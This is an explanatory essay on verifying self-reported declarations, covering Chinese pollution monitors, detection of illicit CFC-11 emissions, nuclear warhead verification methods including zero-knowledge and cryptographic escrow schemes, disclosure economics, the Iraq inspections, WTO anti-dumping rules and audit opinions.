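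Automation protects readings from tampering after they leave the instrument, but officials can still alter the air it samples. Chinese media have reported officials spraying water near monitors to lower the readings. Officials might also influence the people who maintain the equipment. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) are investigating whether China's local governments can capture third-party pollution monitors. The satellite data therefore remain useful as an outside check after automation, since local officials have no access to the satellites. But satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they are better for detecting a sudden change in reporting than for checking one station's figure.

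Sensors can measure dust in a street, but many declarations concern things that no instrument can record continuously, such as whether a company investigated a complaint properly.

### A banned gas in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010, with minor exceptions. Countries report their own production. For CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, the reported total had been close to zero since 2006. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades, so scientists can estimate global emissions without visiting a factory:

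emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere + change in the amount present

This is a material balance for the atmosphere, with an opening stock that no government controls. In a rough calculation for about 2016, the air contained around 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or 5.3 million tonnes. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 92,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the amount in the air was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so roughly 69,000 tonnes of new gas must have been entering it each year.

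*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used a more detailed model and estimated CFC-11 emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016. That was 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year above the 2002 to 2012 average, when emissions should have been falling as old foam ran out of gas.

The estimate depends on the assumed lifetime. At 65 years, the rough calculation gives 58,000 tonnes instead of 69,000. A constant error in the lifetime has less effect on the estimated rise, because it shifts the estimates for both periods in the same direction. A change in air circulation is a more serious problem, because it can look like a change in emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with atmospheric models and concluded that the true rise might be as much as 50% smaller, but that circulation could not explain all of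 it.

A measured global total can show that something is wrong long before anyone knows who is responsible. If every government declares almost no production but the true total is thousands of tonnes, at least one declaration must be false, though any particular one may be true. A government may also have made a false declaration in good faith because it did not know about an illegal factory.

At first, it was not even certain that the rise in emissions came from new production. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, and an extra leak of roughly 1% a year would have accounted for the whole rise. Montzka and colleagues thought this improbable because the share escaping each year would have had to double over 15 years, and because US emissions were falling even though demolition of old buildings should have released gas there first.

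To locate the source, scientists compared measurements from different places. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then used stations in South Korea and Japan that were close enough to detect individual plumes. They combined these readings with weather models and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of extra emissions to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was about 40 to 60% of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

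Atmospheric data could not identify a company, or even an industry, so people had to investigate on the ground. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's 2018 investigation, which found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam manufacturers. The Conversation (2019) reports that Chinese authorities also found and closed some illegal production sites. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reports that emissions from the region had fallen back to their pre-2013 level by 2019.

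Atmospheric measurements are about as independent as a source can be. To hide the rise in CFC-11 emissions, someone would have had to tamper with instruments in several countries and keep their readings consistent. Scientists can still misread the measurements, as the uncertainty over atmospheric circulation shows, and the measurements cover only gas that has escaped. Foam releases its gas slowly, so the illegal factories may have made far more CFC-11 than the stations detected. Atmospheric measurements also work poorly for substances that break down within days or have large natural sources.

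To locate emissions of even a long-lived gas, scientists need a station near enough to the source. They don't know where most of the remaining rise came from, partly because the monitoring network has gaps. If the foam factories had been in a region with no station downwind, scientists could have measured the discrepancy for years without finding its source.

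## Checking against a reference that must stay secret

Outside measurements are little help in checking what is inside a nuclear warhead. Its owner keeps the design secret because a leak could help someone else build or improve a bomb, and other states mostly accept that reason. AI developers give a comparable reason when they cite trade secrets.

Arms control treaties have so far avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors picked a deployed missile at random and counted the warheads on it. The inspectors treated each object as a warhead unless the owner showed that it was not nuclear, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This was safe because the treaty capped deployed warheads, so a state gained nothing by passing off a dummy as real. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would reverse the incentive,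 because a state could hand over a dummy, take credit for destroying a warhead and keep the real weapon. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that no state has yet attempted verified dismantlement under an arms control agreement with another state.

### Testing against agreed thresholds

Inspectors could test whether an object has certain properties, or "attributes", that a warhead should have. Russian scientists designed such a system, with support from US laboratories, under a joint initiative with the IAEA that ran from 1996 to 2002. The inspector sees only whether the object passes three tests, which Yan and Glaser list in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*: the object contains plutonium, it contains more than 2 kg of it, and the plutonium has less than one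 part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, as weapons-grade plutonium does.

The owner also knows the thresholds and can cheat as far as they allow. Suppose each warhead contains 4 kg of plutonium, which the United States has said is hypothetically enough for one device. The owner could remove 1.9 kg from each and submit the remaining 2.1 kg. After five warheads, it would have kept 9.5 kg, more than one significant quantity, and all five objects would have passed. A threshold of 3.9 kg would prevent this, but it would reveal roughly how much plutonium the warhead contains and reject a genuine design that used 3 kg.

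*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) argues that this problem is general. Warhead designs are so diverse that a range wide enough to include them all would also include objects that are not weapons. The dimensions of the internal parts would be much harder to fake, but the owner could not agree to write them into a treaty. Uranium weapons are even harder to test this way, because other materials in the weapon easily absorb the gamma rays from uranium-235.

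### Matching a reference warhead

In a template check, inspectors compare each object with a reference warhead of the same type. The two sides have to agree on how closely the measurements should match, but not on what the measurements should be. The tolerance can therefore be narrow enough to expose an owner who removes part of the plutonium.

American laboratories have shown that such matching works on real weapons. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories that needs only the gamma-ray counts in 16 energy bands. In a blind test, an instrument from Oak Ridge correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component. But *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) reports that individual weapons were very difficult to tell apart in tests at Pantex, the US assembly plant. Inspectors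 would therefore also need tags or seals to avoid counting the same warhead twice.

The reference measurements are secret, so someone has to store them safely between inspections. Kane and colleagues suggest "dual key" storage. A more serious weakness is that the owner supplies the reference. If the owner supplies a dummy and then submits more dummies of the same kind, every object will match the reference, just as a false opening stock passes the material balance.

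### How inspectors can know that the reference is genuine

The most promising answer is for inspectors to take the reference from weapons the owner relies on for its own defence. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests an unannounced visit to a random launch site, where inspectors would pick a random warhead from a missile on active duty. Because the owner cannot know which warhead they will choose, it would have to put dummies on most of its missiles to be confident of passing one off, and so give up much of its deterrent.

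Suppose a state has 400 single-warhead missiles and has secretly put identical dummies on 20 of them. If inspectors pick one warhead at random as the reference, it has a 5% chance of being a dummy. If they pick three and compare them, the chance that all three are dummies is about 1 in 9,300. The chance that one or two are dummies is 14%, in which case the three will not match and the inspectors will know something is wrong.

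The inspectors then have to keep track of the chosen warhead on its way to the measuring equipment. They would watch the owner's staff remove it from the missile and place it in a container, then seal the container and check the seal on arrival. States treat the routes and schedules of warhead transport as secret, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative advises against inspections on the road. The inspectors would therefore rely on the seal to show that the same warhead arrived. If the owner can open the seal undetected, the owner can swap the warhead and defeat the purpose of selecting it at random. The inspectors would also have to measure the reference in the same kind of container as the later objects, because the container affects the radiation that reaches the detector.

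Even approved seals may take years to arrange. Pantex needed about five years to choose, certify and set up an identification device for its own use, because anything attached to or placed near a warhead must pass safety and security reviews.

Random selection from missiles also cannot provide a reference for warheads that are not mounted on missiles. These include many retired and tactical weapons, which a dismantlement treaty might well cover first. For these, Kane and colleagues suggest measuring many objects that the owner declares to be identical and deriving the reference from them statistically. This could expose a few dummies among many real warheads, but not an owner who had faked most of the group.

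Inspectors could also run an attribute test on the reference itself, which Tewell lists as a possible way to establish a template. To pass, a dummy would have to contain, say, 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. That makes the fraud more expensive, but the dummy would still not have to be a weapon.

None of these methods proves that the reference would explode. With random selection and good seals, inspectors can establish that it came from a missile in service. This is strong evidence that the warhead is real, because few states would knowingly arm themselves with dummies. The 2017 experiment leaves the remaining doubt as an open question, since resolving it would require classified knowledge of how a country moves and stores its warheads.

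Once they have a reference, inspectors can check a random sample of the declared warheads, as they would with drums of plutonium.

### One device that both sides must trust

Attribute and template systems usually measure secret data and show only the verdict, often as a green or red light. An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that keep the data from the inspectors. The owner must be sure that the device does not leak secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that its verdict is correct.

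The owner of a warhead and the inspectors have to trust the same device. The owner will not allow the inspectors' device near the warhead unless it trusts that device not to record the design. The inspectors have no reason to believe the owner's device, which might have a hidden switch that makes it report a pass. Each side has a reason to suspect any part that the other made or kept unsupervised.

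Inspectors can examine the device before it measures a warhead, but afterwards the device may contain secrets, so the owner may not let them take it apart. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in 2014 that no inspecting party had yet been able to authenticate a system with a built-in barrier after it measured a classified item.

A simpler device is easier to check. Modern chips have millions of parts too small to inspect by X-ray, so some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s instead. Kowitt and colleagues built an even simpler barrier, with no digital processor or software. It has about 500 ordinary components, each roughly a centimetre in size, which either side can X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might contain secrets. The barrier is less flexible, however, because changing what it measures means adjusting or rebuilding the hardware.

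Cutting open a component destroys it, so Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply several copies of the device. The owner would take all but two apart and use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that tampering goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)] for n copies, or about 2% for ten, which is the chance that two rigged copies would both survive. A single rigged copy among ten would survive 20% of the time, so if one were enough to leak a secret, the owner might want many more than ten.

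### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting the secret data. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two objects are the same.

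Inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object to a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture of the design. To hide the picture, the owner "preloads" each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons the genuine warhead would block. Suppose there are three detectors, and each would count 100 neutrons with nothing in the way.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
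|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Preload made for a genuine warhead | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Neutrons that pass through a dummy | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| **Total for a dummy with the genuine preload** | **100** | **120** | **100** |

The inspectors see only the totals. If the object is genuine, every total is 100, which they could have predicted without any measurement, so they learn nothing about the design. They can identify the dummy because its middle total is 120.

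A dishonest owner could instead preload 40, 50 and 20, which would give the dummy a flat total of 100. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the object under test. If the set made for the dummy ends up behind the reference, the totals are 100, 80 and 100, which exposes the fraud. The owner has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, but only about a 3% chance (1 in 32) of escaping it in all of five rounds.

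An owner who cheats also risks revealing secrets, because a result that isn't flat contains information about the objects. An honest owner doesn't run this risk as long as the preloads are accurate.

Random variation in the counts could give the design away too. When the expected count is 100 neutrons, the actual count will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100. If the owner set the left preload to exactly 40, only the 60 neutrons from the measurement would vary, typically by about 8. After many repetitions, the inspectors could notice the smaller variation and work out that the measurement contributed 60. The owner therefore creates the preload by exposing the detectors to real neutrons, so that the preload also varies randomly and the total varies as it would with no object in the beam.

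### Tests with metal cubes and uranium plates

The 2014 proposal relied on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested it with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood. They used seven detectors without electronics. Each was a tube of gel in which a fast neutron can turn a tiny droplet into a visible bubble. With no object in the way, each detector would have collected about 1,200 bubbles over ten exposures.

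When the cubes matched the reference, the result was flat apart from the expected random variation. The system easily detected three of the four dummies the researchers then tried: a reversed pattern, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. It detected the fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, less clearly. Random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would have rejected that dummy if they allowed 5% false alarms but not if they allowed only 1%. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one angle and one neutron energy, so it showed that the principle works but not that the system could check a warhead.

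Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose an owner presents one genuine reference and nine dummies, and a dummy has a 10% chance of passing a test that it should fail. The owner would have a 19% chance of evading detection in one round. A second, independent round would reduce this to about 4%.

Beams of slower neutrons can identify the material as well as the shape, because each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at its own set of energies. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, simulated a comparison based on this effect. Kowitt and colleagues have now used their analogue device to compare real uranium plates. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the device can select an energy by counting only the neutrons that arrive during a set time window. It used two time windows, one for energies that uranium-235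 absorbs strongly and one for energies that it doesn't. An extra uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam stopped inspectors from working out how much uranium-235 the object contained.

The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium. The difference was six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the plates were flat and at opposite extremes of enrichment, which made them easy to tell apart. The result also comes from the two days when the neutron source was stable enough. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the device on plutonium or on dummies with the right material in the wrong shape.

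These tests show only that an object matches the reference. If the reference in the three-detector example were a dummy, the owner could preload every set for dummies, and every total would be 100, whatever the inspectors chose. Philippe and colleagues say that their protocol needs a reference warhead that inspectors already believe to be genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile.

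### Sealing a declaration now and opening it later

The number and location of a state's weapons may be as sensitive as their design. The United States has asked North Korea for a full list of its nuclear sites, but North Korea might reasonably see that as a list of targets if talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea write the whole list at the start, seal it and open it one entry at a time.

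The seal is a cryptographic commitment. The state puts its list through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing a single character produces a completely different digest. With a digest of 256 binary digits, the state would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two texts with the same digest, far more than any computer could make. So once it has published the digest, it can't substitute another list.

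A digest alone does not hide a text that others can guess. If the entry reads "Site 4: 12 warheads", an outsider could compute the digest of that entry with every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matches. So the state adds a long random number to each entry and keeps that number secret until it opens the entry. The inspectors can also supply a random number for the state to include, which proves that the state computed the digest after receiving it.

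To open one entry without the others, the state arranges the digests in a tree. With four sites, it works like this:

1. The state computes a digest for each site: D1, D2, D3 and D4.
2. It hashes D1 and D2 together to get D12, and D3 and D4 together to get D34.
3. It hashes D12 and D34 together and publishes only the result, the top digest.
4. To open site 4, it reveals the text and random number for that site, along with D3 and D12.
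5. The inspectors compute D4, then D34, then the top digest, and check that it equals the published one.

They now know that site 4 was on the original list, and they have learned nothing about the other three.

For North Korea, the proposal divides the map into 151,200 points about a mile apart and gives each an entry. The country probably has only 100 to 200 relevant sites, so most entries would record that nothing is there. If satellite images showed suspicious activity at one of these points, the inspectors could ask North Korea to open its entry. If the entry listed a site, they could inspect it later in the agreed order. If it did not, they would need a special inspection, and North Korea could no longer claim that it had been about to declare the site.

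Hash functions can become insecure over time. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same digest under SHA-1, a once-standard function. A state that could do this could prepare two declarations and later reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that the declaration stays protected as long as one of them remains secure.

### A false entry under a sound seal

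A seal cannot show that a declaration is complete or correct, so inspectors have to check both by other means. Suppose a state has 120 warheads and seals a list of 100. Over the next few years it opens every entry, the digests all match, and the inspectors find 100 genuine warheads. The seal has worked as intended, but the state still has 20 warheads that it never declared. A seal also cannot show whether an entry for 12 warheads refers to real warheads or dummies.

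Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to make its first list complete. Their argument is persuasive only if inspectors can find and enter undeclared sites. In 1993 North Korea refused access to the two suspected waste sites, and a sealed list would not have gotten inspectors into them.

A seal is most useful if the audited party makes it before knowing which figures it will need. If the warehouse manager who reported 400 crates had sealed his opening stock count in January, he could not have adjusted it to hide later thefts, though he could still have lied about crates already missing. If the Moscow laboratory had lodged a digest of its database in 2015, WADA could have shown that the 2019 version was different without a whistleblower's copy. The digest would not have revealed the original entries or whether they were true.

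UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests combining sealed declarations with random checks, even without a treaty. A state that promised to limit its silo-based missiles would make a cryptographically protected declaration. A public random number generator would then select silos, and the state would show that they were empty while satellites watched. Suppose the state declares 40 silos empty but four contain missiles. A draw of ten has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. Because the state has already sealed its declaration, it can't reclassify those silos after the draw. However, the draw can't select a silo that the state left off its declaration.

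## Deciding what a refusal or an unexplained gap proves

A state that leaves a silo off its sealed list may also refuse to let inspectors visit it, or say that the records are lost. The inspectors then have to decide how much that counts against the state. Under the best-known economic argument, silence is the strongest possible evidence against the state, but the argument holds only under conditions that verification bodies rarely have.

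### Why a silent seller should have bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie, but may keep quiet. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so even a monopolist reveals the true number.

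Suppose a third of the boxes hold no apples, a third hold 50 and a third hold 100. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay for the average, 50. Sellers with 100 apples would therefore disclose their count. The remaining boxes would then average 25, so sellers with 50 apples would disclose theirs too, and only those with empty boxes would stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which of several pieces of data to report. He pointed out that the argument assumes the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Inspectors find completeness the hardest thing to check. A buyer who can't check it may not realise that the salesman is withholding something.

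Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the results. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can infer only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator who lets a factory choose three of its twelve monthly readings should therefore expect the three cleanest. If the regulator picks the months at random, the readings are a fair sample of the year.

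People tend to infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran an experiment in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they received repeated feedback, so the informed players benefited from withholding.

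### Innocent reasons for silence

The unravelling stops if the seller might not know how many apples are in the box. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders can't tell whether a manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the odds. If a seller has information with probability p, and a fraction G of the possible findings are bad enough to withhold, the probability that a silent seller has nothing to reveal is

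(1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

Suppose 80% of sellers have the information and the worst quarter of them withhold it. Then 20% of all sellers are silent because they lack the information and another 20% because they are hiding it, so a silent seller is equally likely to be in either group.

Disclosure may also harm the party that makes it. In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, summarised in lecture slides from Duke University (2025), a manager may withhold fairly good news because revealing it would cost more than it gained. In compliance verification, disclosure might give away a trade secret or let an enemy find a military target. Even the best performers can stay silent. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, cite research which found that the highest-rated restaurants do not display their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones do, to stand out from worse ones.

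In the 2015 model, larger damages for withholding often make sellers disclose less, probably because the damages go to the buyer. A buyer who expects compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something will pay more for an item with no disclosure, which gives the seller more reason to stay silent. A fine paid to a regulator would not have this effect, so the result applies only to penalties paid to the buyer.

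### Putting numbers on a refusal

To judge a refusal, the verification body needs to estimate how often compliant parties refuse. Suppose 20% of parties violate a rule and 90% of violators refuse inspection. Among 1,000 parties, 180 violators refuse. If 5% of the 800 compliant parties also refuse, that adds 40 refusals, and the probability that a refusing party is a violator is 180/220, or about 82%. If 30% of them refuse, that adds 240, and the probability is 180/420, or about 43%.

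| Compliant parties that refuse | Probability of violation after a refusal | Probability of violation after consent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 3% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the refusing party is more likely to be compliant than not, though the refusal doubles the suspicion of a violation. In the last row, compliant parties refuse as often as violators do, so a refusal is no evidence either way. The initial probability of a violation matters just as much. If only 2% of parties violate the rule, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to about 27%, even when only 5% of compliant parties refuse.

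Nobody has good data for most of these figures. Koch, Scheber and Guthe studied four arms control disputes in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) and concluded that authoritarian governments, and governments forced to accept an agreement, are more likely to break it. That is a reason to start with a higher figure for such states. But all four cases involved violations, a weakness that Koch and her co-authors acknowledge, so they can't show how often such states comply. An honest analyst would give a range and state which assumption affects the answer most.

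The verification body can also make a refusal more informative by offering an inspection method that protects the party's secrets, such as the comparison of two warheads that reveals neither design. Suppose 30% of compliant parties refuse the original inspection because they fear for their secrets, but only 5% refuse the new one. If violators refuse both equally often, a refusal raises the probability of violation to 82% under the new method, compared with 43% under the original.

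Several refusals are often weaker evidence than they look. If 90% of violators and 5% of compliant parties refuse a request, one refusal multiplies the odds of violation by 18, which raises a 20% probability to about 82%. A second, independent refusal would raise it to almost 99%. But if the party refuses both requests for the same reason, such as fear of spies, the second refusal adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 82%.

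### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq's case tests this reasoning because investigators eventually learned the answer. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and long-range missiles, and to give them up under international supervision. The IAEA oversaw the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

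Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied that it had a biological weapons programme. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared and kept few records. It admitted part of this the following year. Removals were now the largest unknown in the inspectors' material balance. If Iraq had destroyed everything it claimed, nothing was missing, but only Iraq could say how much it had destroyed.

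Supplier data helped where suppliers had kept good records. UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Foreign companies' records also showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing patients, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would have lasted nearly two centuries, and the medium spoils within several years. About 17 tonnes of the imported medium were missing.

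In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm holding more than half a million pages of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden there.

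Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe a similar sequence in business. If investors learn bad news on their own and managers then release information showing that the situation is better than feared, the managers reveal that they had the information all along. Iraq's admissions had the same effect, which gave inspectors good reason to doubt any later claim that a record did not exist.

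The admissions still did not fully account for Iraq's weapons. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document indicated about 13,000. If the document was complete, 6,500 bombs, with about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were unaccounted for. Iraq also could not prove how much anthrax it had made or destroyed. By contrast, the IAEA (2003) reported that no nuclear disarmament issues were unresolved as of December 1998. The Arms Control Association notes that UNSCOM had much more difficulty than the IAEA in accounting for Iraq's past work.

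Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. By then the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by former IAEA director general Hans Blix, had replaced UNSCOM. In March 2003 UNMOVIC compiled *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page list of open questions. The list had 29 groups of issues, each ending with questions for Iraq, according to UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament* (2003).

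Blix told the Security Council that Iraq should hand over any banned weapons that existed and give credible evidence for the rest. He thought a country with such a developed bureaucracy should be able to find more documents. This was a sensible test because building weapons on that scale requires records, but a government that destroys them in secret has a reason not to record their destruction. Iraq did begin digging up a site where it said it had destroyed biological bombs in 1991, which gave inspectors physical remains to count.

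The United States and its allies invaded later that month. It quickly became evident that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for them, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions over the following years, but these were remnants of the programme that ended in 1991. Koch and colleagues write that investigators obtained full information only through the war, at an "enormous" price.

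The inspectors were right that Iraq had made false declarations and broken the rules, partly by destroying weapons without supervision. Iraq also had missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and inspectors were still watching it destroy them in March 2003. None of this established that the missing chemical and biological weapons still existed. An analyst might have started at even odds and assumed that a state with hidden stocks would fail to account for its old weapons 95% of the time, and a state without them only 10% of the time. Iraq's failure would then have raised the probability of hidden stocks to 90%. But a state that had secretly destroyed its weapons would also usually fail to account for them. If the analyst had assumed 80% instead of 10%, the probability would have been only 54%.

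The number of open issues could mislead in the same way. Many of the gaps had one cause, the unrecorded destruction of 1991, so the 29 groups of unanswered questions were not 29 independent signs of hidden weapons. Someone who treated them as independent would have become nearly certain that the weapons existed.

### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Historians and investigators have proposed several reasons why a government without the weapons did not do more to prove it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders thought they would lose either way, because continued denial kept economic sanctions in place and further revelations also made the Security Council unlikely to lift them. American officials had given them grounds for this belief by suggesting in the 1990s that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein was in power. The case therefore fails to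 meet a condition of the apple-seller argument, which is that buyers reward disclosure.

Braut-Hegghammer adds that the leadership could not fully control its subordinates. That could leave a gap, as it did with anthrax. Iraqi scientists told American investigators after the war that they had dumped some of it near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been afraid to admit it while he was in power. The scientists had the missing information but feared their own government more than the inspectors.

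Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. This would explain some of the obstruction, but it fits poorly with Iraq's public denials and the roughly 12,000-page declaration it submitted in December 2002, since a government trying to look armed would hardly have made either.

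Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying, and American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to listen to Iraqi communications. Fear of spying is a plausible reason to keep inspectors out of palaces and security offices, but it does not explain the missing destruction records.

These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably mattered at different times. Braut-Hegghammer's argument best fits the 1990s, when Iraq made partial admissions after inspectors or defectors had exposed something. By 2003, Iraq may have wanted to close the remaining gaps but been unable to. An inspector who saw only the gaps could not have told these two situations apart.

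### Trade investigators may assume the worst, within limits

Some institutions have rules for deciding cases in which evidence is missing. Trade authorities face this problem in dumping cases, where a company exports goods for less than it charges at home. To calculate the difference, investigators need the exporter's sales records, which an exporter that is dumping has a reason to withhold.

Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Anti-Dumping Agreement allows authorities to decide a case on the "facts available" when an exporter refuses access, fails to supply necessary information within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation. These facts often come from the complaint written by the exporter's competitors. Under an annex to the agreement, withholding information could lead to a less favourable result for the exporter.

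Suppose an exporter's competitors allege that its product sells for $120 at home and $100 abroad, a dumping margin of 20%. If the exporter withholds its prices, the authorities may adopt the 20% figure and base the duty on it. An exporter whose true margin is 40% would then pay a lower duty by withholding its prices. To remove that incentive, the authorities would have to assume a margin at least as high as the true one, which they don't know, and this will sometimes overcharge an exporter whose true margin is small.

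American law allows an adverse inference if the exporter has not cooperated "to the best of its ability". Since 2015 it has not required the Commerce Department to estimate what the rate would have been if the exporter had cooperated. WTO rulings are stricter. They treat the facts available as a reasonable replacement for the missing information and do not let authorities choose facts simply to punish the exporter.

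The WTO agreement's annex also requires the authorities to specify what they need and warn the exporter what will happen if it does not answer. Where practicable, they should check a competitor's allegations against independent sources such as price lists and customs statistics. If an exporter has done its best, they should not discard its information merely because it is imperfect.

A WTO case against the United States shows why these limits matter. American investigators drew an adverse inference against the Japanese company Kawasaki Steel because it had not supplied data from a Californian company that it half owned. Kawasaki could not supply the data because the Californian company, one of the firms that had asked for the duties, had refused to provide it. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States on this point.

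Under this rule, the authority must ask clearly, and the exporter must then answer. An exporter that doesn't answer faces a higher duty, which the authority can revise in a later review. Governments can therefore tolerate some wrong inferences in these cases, but they have much less reason to do so when the consequence is an invasion.

### Auditors who withhold an opinion

A financial auditor who lacks evidence reports a scope limitation, a formal statement that the evidence was not obtainable, and does not assume that the client stole the money. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 510 covers opening balances that a new auditor did not check. ISA 705 sets out the opinions an auditor may give when the evidence is bad or missing.

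ISA 510 first tells the auditor to look for other evidence. If customers pay their January debts in February, the payments confirm that the debts existed. Stock is harder to check. The auditor can work backwards from a later count, but for the warehouse in the opening section, this gives 300 crates only if the auditor assumes that nobody stole any. An unusual profit margin might be a better clue to theft, since the warehouse's owner would have paid for stolen crates that never produced any sales.

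If the other evidence is not enough, the wording depends on how much of the accounts the problem could affect. ISA 705 calls a problem "pervasive" if, for example, it is not confined to particular items or could affect a substantial part of the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
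| The auditor cannot obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

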